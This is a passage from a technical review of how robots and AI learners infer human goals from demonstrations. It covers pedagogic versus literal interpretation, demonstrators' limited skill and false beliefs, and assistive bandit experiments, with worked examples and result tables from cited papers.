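They also proved that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but it can be told about drinks. Suppose nine people walk into a kitchen, three wanting tea and six wanting coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reach for the tea tin first, and the third fills the kettle. Two of the coffee drinkers fill the kettle, and four reach for the coffee tin. Both of the models in the proof have the tea drinkers right:

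| Coffee drinkers' first move | What they did | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the kettle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reach for the coffee tin | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as Model 2 does. Now a learner that starts with even odds on tea and coffee sees someone fill the kettle. Under Model 1 the odds remain even. Under Model 2 the learner is two-thirds sure of coffee, which is right, since two of the three people who filled the kettle want coffee. The probability that the learner assigns to all nine true goals together is 0.125 with Model 1 and 0.148 with Model 2. (The paper has one factor of 2/3 too many in the second product, which would reverse the result. The proof works once this slip is corrected.)

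Model 2 gives the better inferences here because its error happens to offset the learner's. The learner started with even odds, although two-thirds of the people want coffee, and Model 2's error shifts the inferences back towards coffee. With the right starting odds, Model 1 would have given the better inferences, but designers rarely know those odds. The problem is also likely to arise more generally, because a model can score well by predicting habits that have nothing to do with the goal, such as how long people pause. A designer who picks a demonstrator model because it predicts well should therefore check separately that it recovers goals she already knows.

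### The cooking game

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, argued for reading demonstrations as teaching. They expect people to treat a robot as a partner with its own beliefs and to choose actions that inform it. The robot should anticipate this, as a listener anticipates a speaker's reasoning. For example, if a guest says she ate some of the biscuits, her host infers that a few are left, because otherwise she would have said "all".

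*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in a simulated cooking game. Hadfield-Menell presents the same experiments in his thesis. In the game, only the human knows which recipe she wants. On each turn, she and the robot can each prepare one ingredient or wait, and both get a reward of 1 if they make the right dish. In the simplest version, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, while soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes.

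The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who isn't teaching picks at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe: any of the three for soup, and meat or bread for a sandwich. If she picks bread, a literal reader puts the probability of a sandwich at 60%. A pedagogic reader rules out soup, because a teacher who wanted soup would have picked tomatoes.

In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed for this version, a teacher who wants a sandwich waits without picking any ingredient, even bread, because any choice might mislead the robot. This works perfectly when both players understand it, but if a user paused only to look for the bread knife, the robot would also infer that she wanted a sandwich.

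The main experiment had three ingredients and four recipes. Malik and colleagues paired four simulated humans with four robots, and recorded how often each pair made the right dish. "Noisy" humans follow the noisy-choice model from section 1, and half of the robots allow for this noise:

| | Pedagogic reader, assumes no noise | Pedagogic reader, allows for noise | Literal reader, assumes no noise | Literal reader, allows for noise | Average |
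|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Noisy teacher | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-teacher | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Noisy non-teacher | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell summarises the results using the averages in the last column, which are above 90% when the human teaches, about 70% when a rational human doesn't, and about 40% when that human is also noisy. Noise lowers the average by 2.5 percentage points when the human teaches and by 29 when she doesn't. Teaching evidently makes a human much easier to assist and her mistakes less harmful. The same pattern held in a follow-up with ten kinds of simulated human, some of which favoured waiting.

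These averages compare humans, but Hadfield-Menell also writes about robots in the introduction to his thesis, claiming that one that expects teaching achieves high utility in this game even when the human ignores it. He reasons that a teacher still mostly pursues immediate reward and teaches only when choosing between equally good actions, so the robot isn't far wrong about someone who doesn't teach.

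The figures for individual robots partly support him. With a rational non-teacher, the two pedagogic readers succeed 74% and 69% of the time, and the two literal readers 70% and 67%, so the pedagogic reading doesn't hurt her results. (The gaps of a few points are probably chance, since the literal reader that assumes no noise is designed for exactly this human and should score best with her.) But she still gets the wrong dish, or none, on at least a quarter of her attempts, so "high utility" is an overstatement. The claim fits worst for a novice who makes mistakes and doesn't teach. With a noisy non-teacher, the pedagogic readers succeed 36% and 41% of the time, against 48% for the literal reader that allows for noise.

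The simulations are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking. When the humans are noisy and the robots allow for noise, the four pairings score 97%, 75%, 48% and 41%, in the predicted order. The simulations also show why the ranking is hard to use for choosing a robot. Under these conditions, replacing the literal reader with the pedagogic one gains 22 points for teachers and loses 7 for non-teachers, so the pedagogic reader has the higher average if more than about a quarter of users teach.

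The two studies differ mainly in their teachers. In the cooking game, the teachers are programs that teach exactly as the pedagogic reader expects, and that reader makes the right dish nearly every time. Milli and Dragan found the same advantage with simulated teachers, but it disappeared when the teachers were people. Their result matters more to a designer whose users will receive no instruction.

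### A small trial with people, and the need for a shared code

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot of the cooking game with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person made four dishes with a virtual pedagogic reader and four with a virtual literal one, as the number of possible recipes rose from two to five. Overall, the pedagogic reader's advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The pedagogic reader did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with two, three or four.

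This is mildly encouraging for the pedagogic reading, but the five-recipe result comes from only 12 attempts with each robot. The experimenters also told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. People could therefore adapt their demonstrations to each robot, so the pilot tested how robots do when they read demonstrations the way people meant them. It did not test how much worse robots do when they misread them, which Milli and Dragan measured.

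The instructions may have mattered a lot, because a pedagogic reader and its user need to share a code. Hadfield-Menell constructs a game in which the human has two equally good routes to show the robot, neither of which passes any lava. The robot must then choose between an area with lava and one without, and the human may like or dislike lava. The pair could agree that the first route means "go to the lava" and the second means "avoid it", or the reverse. Either code works perfectly if both players use it, but if they use opposite codes, the robot makes the wrong choice every time. A literal reader, which learns nothing from the route, would be right half the time.

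The cooking game is safer than this because tomatoes belong in soup, so the natural signal also helps make the soup. Hadfield-Menell suggests that robust teaching may be easier when the human's actions have at least some direct effect on the outcome. On this view, a designer who wants to read demonstrations as teaching should prefer tasks in which the informative action is also a sensible step towards the goal.

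A teacher also has to keep track of what the learner already believes, and earlier cooperative games assumed that she knows this. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Its simulated human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's beliefs and gives more weight to those that would explain the robot's actions. In the paper's larger cooking games, this method scored higher than three alternatives, including one in which the human's choices were noisy but she didn't estimate the robot's beliefs.

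They then varied the human's β. At 0.5 she acted too randomly for either player to learn much about the other. More reliable humans understood the robot sooner, with their estimates of its beliefs becoming accurate after about 260, 140 and 80 steps at β values of 1, 5 and 10. But the robot ended up less sure of the human's true goal at 10 than at 5. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational humans are worse at producing informative actions. Their humans were all simulated and each result is an average of ten runs, so this is at most a hint that someone who does a task more reliably can be worse at teaching it.

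### Users whom a literal reader cannot hear

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) make the most direct recent case for reading a demonstration as teaching in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They point out that a literal reader can leave a user unable to get what she wants, however carefully she acts.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. They have already stacked two, and each will add one more, the human first. The wide shape needs both of the remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure that she wants the wide shape, and she does. She puts her block at the side. A literal reader knows that someone who wanted the tall shape would have done this half the time, so it raises its estimate to only

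0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its own block on top. If the human had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape, so she has no move that produces the wide one. This happens whenever the robot's initial estimate for the wide shape is below one third. Assuming a more reliable human doesn't help, because the calculation already treats her as perfectly reliable.

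A pedagogic reader reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top first to avoid confusion, since either order would serve her equally well. A block at the side must then mean she wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal can be signalled this way without making the human do any worse at the task, one round of such reasoning is enough. If the human teaches as though the robot will read her actions literally, and the robot expects her to teach that way, they do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along.

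They acknowledge the objection that this makes the robot more sensitive to whether the user intends to teach. They reply that, even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate, she has more control over the outcome because the robot responds more strongly to her actions. Extending their example to people who don't teach gives a mixed verdict on this reply:

| Share of non-teachers who get the shape they want | Literal reader | Pedagogic reader |
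|---|---|---|
| Those who want the wide shape | 0% | 100% |
| Those who want the tall shape | 100% | 50% |
| All users, if 20% want the wide shape | 80% | 60% |
| All users, if 50% want the wide shape | 50% | 75% |

If the robot's initial estimate of 20% is accurate, the literal reader satisfies more people but fails everyone with the rarer goal. The pedagogic reader has a lower average but is better for the worst-served users, so each reader is robust in one of the senses from section 1. If the initial estimate is wrong and half of users want the wide shape, the pedagogic reader is better on both measures. The reply therefore holds when a designer knows little about her users' goals or cares most about the unusual ones, but not when she has good statistics and wants the highest average.

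Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on simulated humans, and their proof requires a human who acts on very small advantages. Their teacher reasons about a literal robot. If that robot has a β of 10 and the same initial estimate of 20%, a teacher who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.0025 points, out of a possible 2, by putting her block on top first. A perfectly rational player would act on that difference, but a person probably wouldn't notice it. Once the teacher knows that the robot will treat a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, choosing correctly is worth the full 2 points, but she has to learn somehow how the robot will interpret her block. In the cooking pilot, the experimenters told people which robot expected to be taught.

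## How lack of skill distorts a demonstration

The noisy humans in the cooking game made their mistakes at random. Real novices also make systematic mistakes, and a learner that assumes the demonstrator is competent will misinterpret these as preferences.

A person can know exactly what she wants and still fail to show it. Her hand may slip, at random or in the same way each time. The controls may not let her do what she intends, or she may misjudge how the machine responds to them. She may also plan only a few steps ahead, or leave something out of her picture of the task. (People who don't yet know what they want are a separate problem.)

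### Slips

A random slip is an unintended input that varies between attempts, such as nudging a joystick left instead of up. Ten attempts at a task might go wrong in ten different places. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly competent mistakes each slip for a preference, as with the novice who pressed B by accident. But slips in different directions tend to cancel out over many demonstrations.

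The noisy-choice model allows for random slips but assumes that serious ones are rare. With a β of 3, an option worth 1 less than another is about 20 times less likely to be chosen. That may fit someone choosing between two dishes, but it fits a trembling hand less well, since a jerk that spills the coffee may be as likely as one that only tilts the cup. The learner then sees more spills than the formula predicts for a person who minds spilling, and underestimates how much the person minds.

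A systematic error recurs whenever the same situation does. For example, a user with a stiff wrist might drift to the right every time she pushes the stick forward. The learner infers that she prefers the right-hand side, and more demonstrations strengthen that inference. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of someone who keeps forgetting her passwords. A learner that observes her key presses might infer that she intends to keep resetting her passwords.

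One remedy is to model what people intend to do separately from what they physically do. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) describes a system that distinguishes the physical action a user intended from the one the interface measured, and corrects the user's commands accordingly. In a study with ten people, this significantly reduced completion time, workload and frustration. The study measured how well people controlled the robot, but didn't test how much better a learner would infer goals from the corrected commands.

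### When the best behaviour is out of reach

Limited control is harder to correct. A person's choice set is the set of behaviours she can demonstrate, and sometimes the best behaviour isn't in it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Keeping the cup upright requires careful coordination of many joints. A skilled user can do it, but this user can only keep the cup from tipping over, so she tilts it every time even though she wants it upright.

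Limited control therefore leaves a ceiling in the record, as her attempts come close to a certain standard and never pass it. A learner that assumes competence infers that she is content with that standard. Suppose it is considering two goals:

| | Upright | Tilted | Spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if uprightness matters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward if only spilling matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner starts with even odds, uses a β of 3 and sees a tilted cup. If it assumes that she could have done any of the three, it calculates

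P(tilted | uprightness matters) = e³ / (e⁶ + e³ + 1) = 0.047

P(tilted | only spilling matters) = e³ / (e³ + e³ + 1) = 0.488

The learner's probability that uprightness matters falls from 0.5 to 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.488) = 0.09. If its model excludes the upright outcome because the demonstrator could not achieve it, the demonstration has probability e³ / (e³ + 1) = 0.953 whether or not uprightness matters, and the learner's probability stays at 0.5.

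Further demonstrations make the first learner worse. After three demonstrations with a tilted cup, it puts the probability that uprightness matters below 0.1%, while the second learner still puts it at 50%.

The inferred goal can even be the opposite of the true one. Jonnavittula and Losey also imagine a user who can't avoid spilling three quarters of the coffee. If the learner compares her with people who could spill any amount from none to all, and considers only the goals "keep it upright" and "spill it", it concludes at any β above zero that she wants to spill it.

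### Which way to err

A learner will seldom know someone's exact choice set, the behaviours that person could have demonstrated, so the designer has to decide whether to risk overestimating or underestimating it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually includes every behaviour the machine could perform, which overestimates what most users can demonstrate. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that underestimating is safer.

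The proof assumes a user who always picks the best behaviour she can manage. The learner therefore keeps a goal as a candidate only if none of the behaviours it assumes she can manage would have served that goal better than the one she demonstrated. If the learner assumes she can do more than she can, that set may include a behaviour that serves her true goal better than anything she could do. The learner then rules out the true goal, and in the worst case becomes certain of a wrong one.

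If the assumed set is too small, her demonstration is still the best option in it for her true goal, so the learner never rules that goal out. But too many other goals may also remain possible. In the worst case, the set contains only the demonstration, which is then the best option for every goal, and the learner learns nothing.

Waiting for the user to reveal her choice set doesn't work, because someone who is trying to do well rarely demonstrates her worst options. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a user with a β of 5 can tilt the cup or flip it over. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that she has flipped it at least once is at most 29%.

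Their algorithm therefore generates the alternatives itself. It starts with the user's demonstrations and adds three kinds of variation: paths with small random deformations, similar paths that need fewer joystick inputs, and similar paths on which the inputs change less. It then applies the noisy-choice formula to this set alone. This assumes that anyone who managed the demonstration could also have managed a sloppier or simpler version.

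The sloppier versions let the learner work out what she wanted but couldn't show. Suppose the user in the example above could also have tilted the cup steeply, which is worth 0.5 if uprightness matters and 1 if only spilling does. She still can't hold it upright. Her slight tilt now has a probability of 0.786 if uprightness matters and 0.488 if it doesn't, so the learner's belief that it matters rises to 0.62. After three slight tilts, that belief reaches 0.81, although she has never held the cup upright.

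Jonnavittula and Losey tested the algorithm with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to steer an arm with seven joints. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the coffee cup. In another, participants had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle but couldn't rotate the gripper. In a third, they had to stack a marker while the software added noise to the arm's motion. Each person gave three to five demonstrations per task. A learner that assumed participants could do anything reproduced their flawed behaviour. Adding only random deformations did not recover what participants meant. The full algorithm inferred rewards closer to the true ones and produced nearly optimal paths, and participants rated it significantly higher.

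The study supports the method for users whose controls hold them back, but the researchers imposed the same obstacles on everyone, so no condition had a skilled user who could show exactly what she wanted. The extra safety disadvantages this kind of user. If she tilts the cup slightly on purpose, a learner that compares her only with sloppier people will gradually conclude that she wants it upright.

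Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give what looks like the opposite advice, which is to err towards a large choice set. They simulated people who picked the best available path across a grid with lava, and gave the learner a wrong idea of which paths were available. The table shows the average regret compared with a learner that knew the right set, so a negative number means that the error helped:

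| The learner's assumed choice set | The best option is within the person's reach | The best option is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Too large | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Too small | 0.04 | cannot arise |
| Includes some impossible options and omits some possible ones | 0.00 | 2.06 |

The best option here means the best one in either the person's set or the learner's. A learner whose set is too small includes only options the person can carry out, so the last column can't apply to it. On average, a large set helps slightly with people who can carry out the best option. With people who can't, a set that is too small works better on average, and this is what Jonnavittula and Losey recommend. The smaller differences are uncertain because each average comes from 24 widely scattered cases.

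The figure of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of nearly 25. The learner makes its worst errors when the demonstration is the worst option in its assumed set, because it then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what she actually wants. Including some worse options prevents this, and Jonnavittula and Losey's sloppier alternatives will usually be worse than the demonstration. The two papers do conflict on confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that sets that were too small tended to make the learner overconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey found, both in their proof and in simulations, that such sets made it overcautious. Their proof covers only a learner that doesn't allow for noise, so underestimating a person doesn't guarantee caution in practice.

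### False beliefs about how the machine responds

A user may have full control of the inputs but misunderstand their effects. Someone who believes that a robot arm stops the moment she releases the stick, when it actually keeps moving briefly, will consistently overshoot. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such behaviour as nearly optimal given the person's beliefs about how the system responds.

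In one study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and often crashed. They knew the goal but couldn't demonstrate it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of how to complete the task at 6.4, but the statement "my intended actions were carried out" at only 2.75.

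A false belief of this kind produces errors, such as braking too late on every descent, that all fit the same wrong rule. To use this pattern, Reddy and colleagues observed people attempting landings with known goals, then searched for the version of the game's physics that best explained their actions. That version ran slower than the real game. When software converted each input into the action that would produce the result the player seemed to expect, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. However, slower physics would also fit the actions of someone with slow reactions, so part of what looks like a false belief may be limited control. Unassisted players took only 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 when assisted.

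Reddy and colleagues used the players to test assistance and simulated demonstrators in a grid to test reward inference. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of demonstrators with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs the new method had estimated.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had a learner infer the landing pad's location from real players' behaviour in their version of the game. The ten players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre, so a learner that assumed they were competent would tend to place the pad too close to the middle. The learner's error shrank as the researchers shifted its demonstrator model from a near-perfect player towards a copy of the real ones. The copy combined the behaviour of all ten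 players, so the result doesn't show how well one could model a single novice.

People can also overestimate their control. Hong and colleagues simulated a demonstrator in a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, but she believed such accidents were rarer. She headed past lava for a distant goal when a closer, safer reward was available. A learner that assumes she judged the danger accurately will overestimate how much she values the distant goal.

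### Planning only a few steps ahead

A demonstrator who plans only a few steps ahead biases the estimate in the opposite direction. She takes a small reward nearby and misses a larger one further away, so the learner underestimates how much she values the larger one. The sign of short planning is that she takes the larger reward whenever it is close enough for her to consider.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated this failure and several others. In one of its grids, a demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the smaller of two rewards because the larger is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes her choices are noisy infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same. Across the paper's randomly generated tasks, treating systematic failures as noise could leave the learner with worse beliefs than it had before seeing any behaviour.

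They also found that a demonstrator's short planning horizon can help a learner that knows about it. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four, so the learner could only guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged too. This difference raised the probability the learner typically gave the true reward function from 25% to about 50%. But the learner had been told exactly how far ahead the driver planned, which no designer knows about a real novice.

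### A simplified picture of the task

People also simplify a task before they plan, because considering every detail is tiring. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the simplified version a construal. In one example, Alice prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She treats all buildings as obstacles, so she ends up at the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she considered the route through the building wrongly infers that she prefers the restaurant.

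Alice's routes on other days reveal her construal. She ignores every shortcut, including those that would help her, and goes to the bakery whenever an open street leads there. Rane and colleagues simulated a walker like Alice in three grids, only one of which let the walker reach her preferred goal without a shortcut. Standard inference became confident of the wrong preference because the walker visited the other goal twice as often. Inferring her construal and reward together gave the correct preference.

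One hundred people then viewed the routes and judged whether the walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal she preferred. Their answers were closer to the joint method's, so people seem to make this allowance for each other. Because the walkers were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real demonstrators simplify a task this way.

Mathematically, a construal is much like a false belief about a machine, since both replace the true consequences of an action with imagined ones. In practice, a construal may be easier to fix. Alice only needs to be told about the door, but a lander pilot who is told that gravity is stronger than she thinks still has to learn when to brake.

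Failing to notice some options can also limit a demonstrator's choice set. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A learner that assumes she compared them with a cheaper pack will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

### Why one beta is not enough

Giving novices a lower β does not fix all these failures. In the coffee example, it slows the wrong inference but does not reverse it. If the learner treats upright as having been possible and uses a β of 0.3 instead of 3, five tilted cups still reduce the probability it assigns to uprightness mattering to 0.35.

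The lower β also makes the learner give too little weight to good evidence. Suppose the learner correctly models her as able only to tilt or spill the cup, and starts with even odds that she minds spills. After five cups without a spill, it assigns a 96% probability that she minds them if β is 3, but only 67% if β is 0.3. A single β can't describe someone who reliably avoids spills but can't control the tilt.

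Estimating β from her behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Under the formula, the probability of a tilted cup approaches one half as β rises if only spilling matters, but never exceeds one third if uprightness matters. A long run of tilted cups therefore fits best with a highly reliable person who doesn't care about uprightness, even if she tilts them because she can't keep them upright.

Steinhardt and Evans found a similar problem with procrastination. They simulated a person, Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task she cared about and did it on the last day. After six days, a learner that estimated her noise level along with her goal was very confident that she didn't care about the task. When she finished it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to heavy noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate. Another learner that allowed for people overvaluing the near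 future never became confident that she didn't care.

Treating a systematic failure as noise also wastes information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that learns how behaviour relates to reward instead of assuming that people behave well. The paper reports that the method coped with very noisy behaviour, but did substantially better when the errors were systematic and could be traced back to the goal. In one test, the method used gestures that only reached towards a location to infer that a simulated robot should put an object there. It scored 0.82 for closeness to the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot trained on the true reward, while methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

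The demonstrator model doesn't have to be perfect. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner did much better than the noisy-choice model if it had the right type of failure but the wrong degree. Hong and colleagues proved a more general result:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × mismatch

The mismatch is the average difference between the learner's predictions and the person's behaviour across the situations she visits. The constant c depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the goal. The result requires behaviour to respond to the goal in a regular way, so that an action that becomes less appealing as a reward rises doesn't become more appealing again as the reward rises further. The researchers proved that without this condition, even a tiny mismatch can cause a very large error, though only through a contrived pattern of behaviour that they consider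 unlikely in practice.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate one for each feature of the task, because demonstrators pay more attention to some features than others. If the first demonstrations leave a feature unclear, the robot directs the person's attention to it and asks for more demonstrations, then applies different β values to the new ones. This suits a user who forgot about the tilt of the cup, but the joystick user was already thinking about it, and a reminder won't enable her to hold the cup upright.

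## Demonstrators who are still learning what they want

The joystick user in section 4 knows she wants the cup upright but can't hold it that way. Other novices don't yet know what they want. Someone who has never tried a tool, drink or kind of music has to try it to find out whether she likes it, so her early choices are guesses. A learner that treats these guesses as preferences will keep repeating them.

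Hadfield-Menell illustrates this with a woman who has one drink, tea or coffee, every morning. One gives her a reward of 1 and the other gives her 0, but she doesn't yet know which is which. Making the drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. A robot can make one before she wakes up, which avoids that reduction, or leave her to make her own.

If she knows her own taste, as the human does in the cooperative game of section 2, the robot should watch for a day and then make whatever she made. But if she doesn't know, she picks her first drink at random, and copying that choice earns her an expected 0.5 a day. She would do better without the robot, because from the second day she would know what she likes and get 0.9 a day. The best plan is for the robot to make a drink on the first day so that she finds out whether she likes it, let her make her own on the second day, and copy that choice afterwards.

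| The robot's plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Each later day | Total over 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy her first choice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| Make a drink, watch, then copy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 9.4 |

Most of the gain comes from copying the demonstrator's choice from the right day. A robot that did nothing for two days and then copied her second choice would reach 9.3.

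Making the first drink matters more if she is reluctant to experiment. In a variant where making drinks costs her nothing, Hadfield-Menell imagines someone who expects each drink to be worth −1 until she has tried it, and who always picks the one with the higher estimate. The first drink she tries turns out to be worth 0 or 1, which is better than −1 either way, so she never tries the other. Half the time, she is stuck with the wrong drink. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because her choices never change. The robot has to serve her both drinks before it can learn her taste from her choices.

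### Recovering preferences from choices alone

The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. On each turn, a player pulls one of several arms and receives a reward drawn from that arm's own distribution. She doesn't know the distributions, so she has to balance exploring, which means trying arms to see what they pay, against exploiting the arm that looks best so far. In this setting, regret is the reward she loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

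regret = sum over all arms of (best arm's average reward − this arm's average reward) × pulls of this arm

This includes the cost of finding out, so even an excellent player has some regret.

In the inverse bandit problem, an observer sees which arms a player pulls and has to infer the rewards from the pulls alone. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) tested how much it matters whether the observer knows that the player is learning. The simulated players had four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and otherwise gave nothing. After five pulls, one observer estimated the four probabilities using the correct model of how the player learned. Another assumed that the player had known the probabilities from the start and picked the best arm except for occasional random slips.

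| How the player chooses | Correct model | Assumes a fully informed player |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy: the arm with the best record, but a random arm one time in ten | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift: the same arm after a reward, otherwise a random different one | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling: each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given her results so far | 0.02 | −0.23 |
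| Upper credible limit: arms that could plausibly turn out well, with added noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index: a near-optimal balance of exploring and exploiting | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Each score is the logarithm of the probability density that the observer assigns to the true payout probabilities. This density is 1 everywhere before the first pull, so the score starts at zero. A positive score means that the observer's beliefs are more accurate than they were at the start, and a negative score means that they are less accurate. If these are natural logarithms, 0.49 corresponds to about 1.6 times the starting density, and −0.23 to about 0.8 times.

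For three of the five players, the observer that assumed a fully informed player would have done better without watching, though the paper's text mentions only two of them. The observer with the correct model doesn't always learn much either. Five pulls by a player who uses Thompson sampling reveal almost nothing about the rewards, and this observer does better because it doesn't draw conclusions from them. Watching a player who was fully informed gave a score of 1.55, so people who know what they want are much easier to learn from, at least at first.

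### Helping someone to find out

In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the player asks for an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. The player then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward, but the robot sees only her requests and its own pulls. The robot can correct her mistakes and make her try new arms, but it can learn about the rewards only from her requests.

If the demonstrator is fully informed and makes only random slips, the robot can simply pull the arm she has requested most often, and its expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. When she is still learning, the same strategy can fail permanently. Suppose she knows what coffee is worth but has never had tea, and her first cup of tea comes from a stale packet. She asks for coffee from then on and the robot serves it, so neither finds out that fresh tea is better.

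Hadfield-Menell describes two ways around this problem. The more robust one is to make sure that she explores. The robot reserves some rounds for trying each arm, regardless of what she requests, and these rounds become rarer as the game goes on. In all other rounds, it pulls the arm she has requested most often so far. Because every arm keeps getting tried, her estimate of each arm's average reward approaches the true value, and she comes to request the best arm more often than any other. The share of rounds spent exploring approaches zero, so the average regret per round does too.

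This works for any player who requests the arm with the best record more often than any other arm. The robot doesn't need to know the details of how she learns. But the robot may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best arm, and the model assumes that she doesn't mind getting tea when she asks for coffee.

### A faster solution that depends on a code

The other solution treats her requests as information about the reward from the last pull. When rewards are all or nothing, a player who follows win-stay-lose-shift reveals every reward this way. She requests the arm that the robot has just pulled if it gave a reward, and a different one if it didn't. The robot can then use the best available bandit strategy, as though it saw every reward itself. Chan and colleagues trained a robot to assist such a player, and its regret over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player.

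Without help, win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy. Suppose arm A gives a reward nine times in ten and arm B one time in ten. The demonstrator leaves A whenever it fails to give a reward, so she spends a tenth of her turns on B and averages 0.82 rewards a turn. A robot that interprets her requests correctly soon infers that A is better and pulls it nearly every time, for an average close to 0.9.

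If she instead uses the opposite code, win-shift-lose-stay, and the robot doesn't know, it mistakes every success for a failure and every failure for a success. It concludes that B succeeds nine times in ten. It then settles on B, the worst arm, and a robot that is better at bandit problems does so sooner. Once it has settled, she gets an average reward of 0.1 per turn.

A person choosing for herself wouldn't follow win-shift-lose-stay, since it means abandoning whatever has just worked. But in this game her requests take effect only through the robot, so either code would work, as with the two routes in the lava game of section 3. Hadfield-Menell also considers versions in which she sometimes pulls an arm herself, either because she and the robot take turns or because the robot decides each time whether to let her. Leaving a good arm then loses her reward, which gives the robot a reason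 to expect win-stay-lose-shift, much as the usefulness of tomatoes in soup helped the players of the cooking game. The disadvantage is that she now has to pull a different arm to report a failure, even if she still thinks the old one is best.

The success of win-stay-lose-shift also shows that the players who learn best on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Chan and colleagues measured how much information 12 variants of the players' strategies revealed about the best arm in the first five rounds. The more information a variant revealed, the lower the regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). Players who chose less randomly tended to be easier to help.

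### When the robot has the wrong idea of how someone learns

Chan and colleagues trained a robot for each kind of player and then paired every robot with every player. The table shows how much the robot changed the player's total reward over 50 rounds, for three of the assumptions that a designer could make:

| Player | Robot trained for this player | Robot trained for epsilon-greedy | Robot trained for a fully informed player |
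|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3.75 | 0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The robot trained for a fully informed player made four of the five players do worse than they did alone. The robot trained for epsilon-greedy helped everyone except the Gittins index player, who already plays so well that even her own robot, which was imperfectly trained, made her do worse. By contrast, the robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift gained 3.75 with the player it was trained for but lost 0.60 with the epsilon-greedy player. A designer who doesn't know how her users learn could therefore reasonably assume that they mostly repeat what has worked and sometimes try something at random.

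In the version where the robot decides whether to let the player pull, the trained robots followed a plan like the one for tea and coffee. They first pulled the arms evenly so that the player could learn what reward each one gave, then let her choose for a while, and finally took over and pulled the arm she seemed to prefer. A robot trained for a fully informed player skipped the first stage.

### What a change in behaviour reveals

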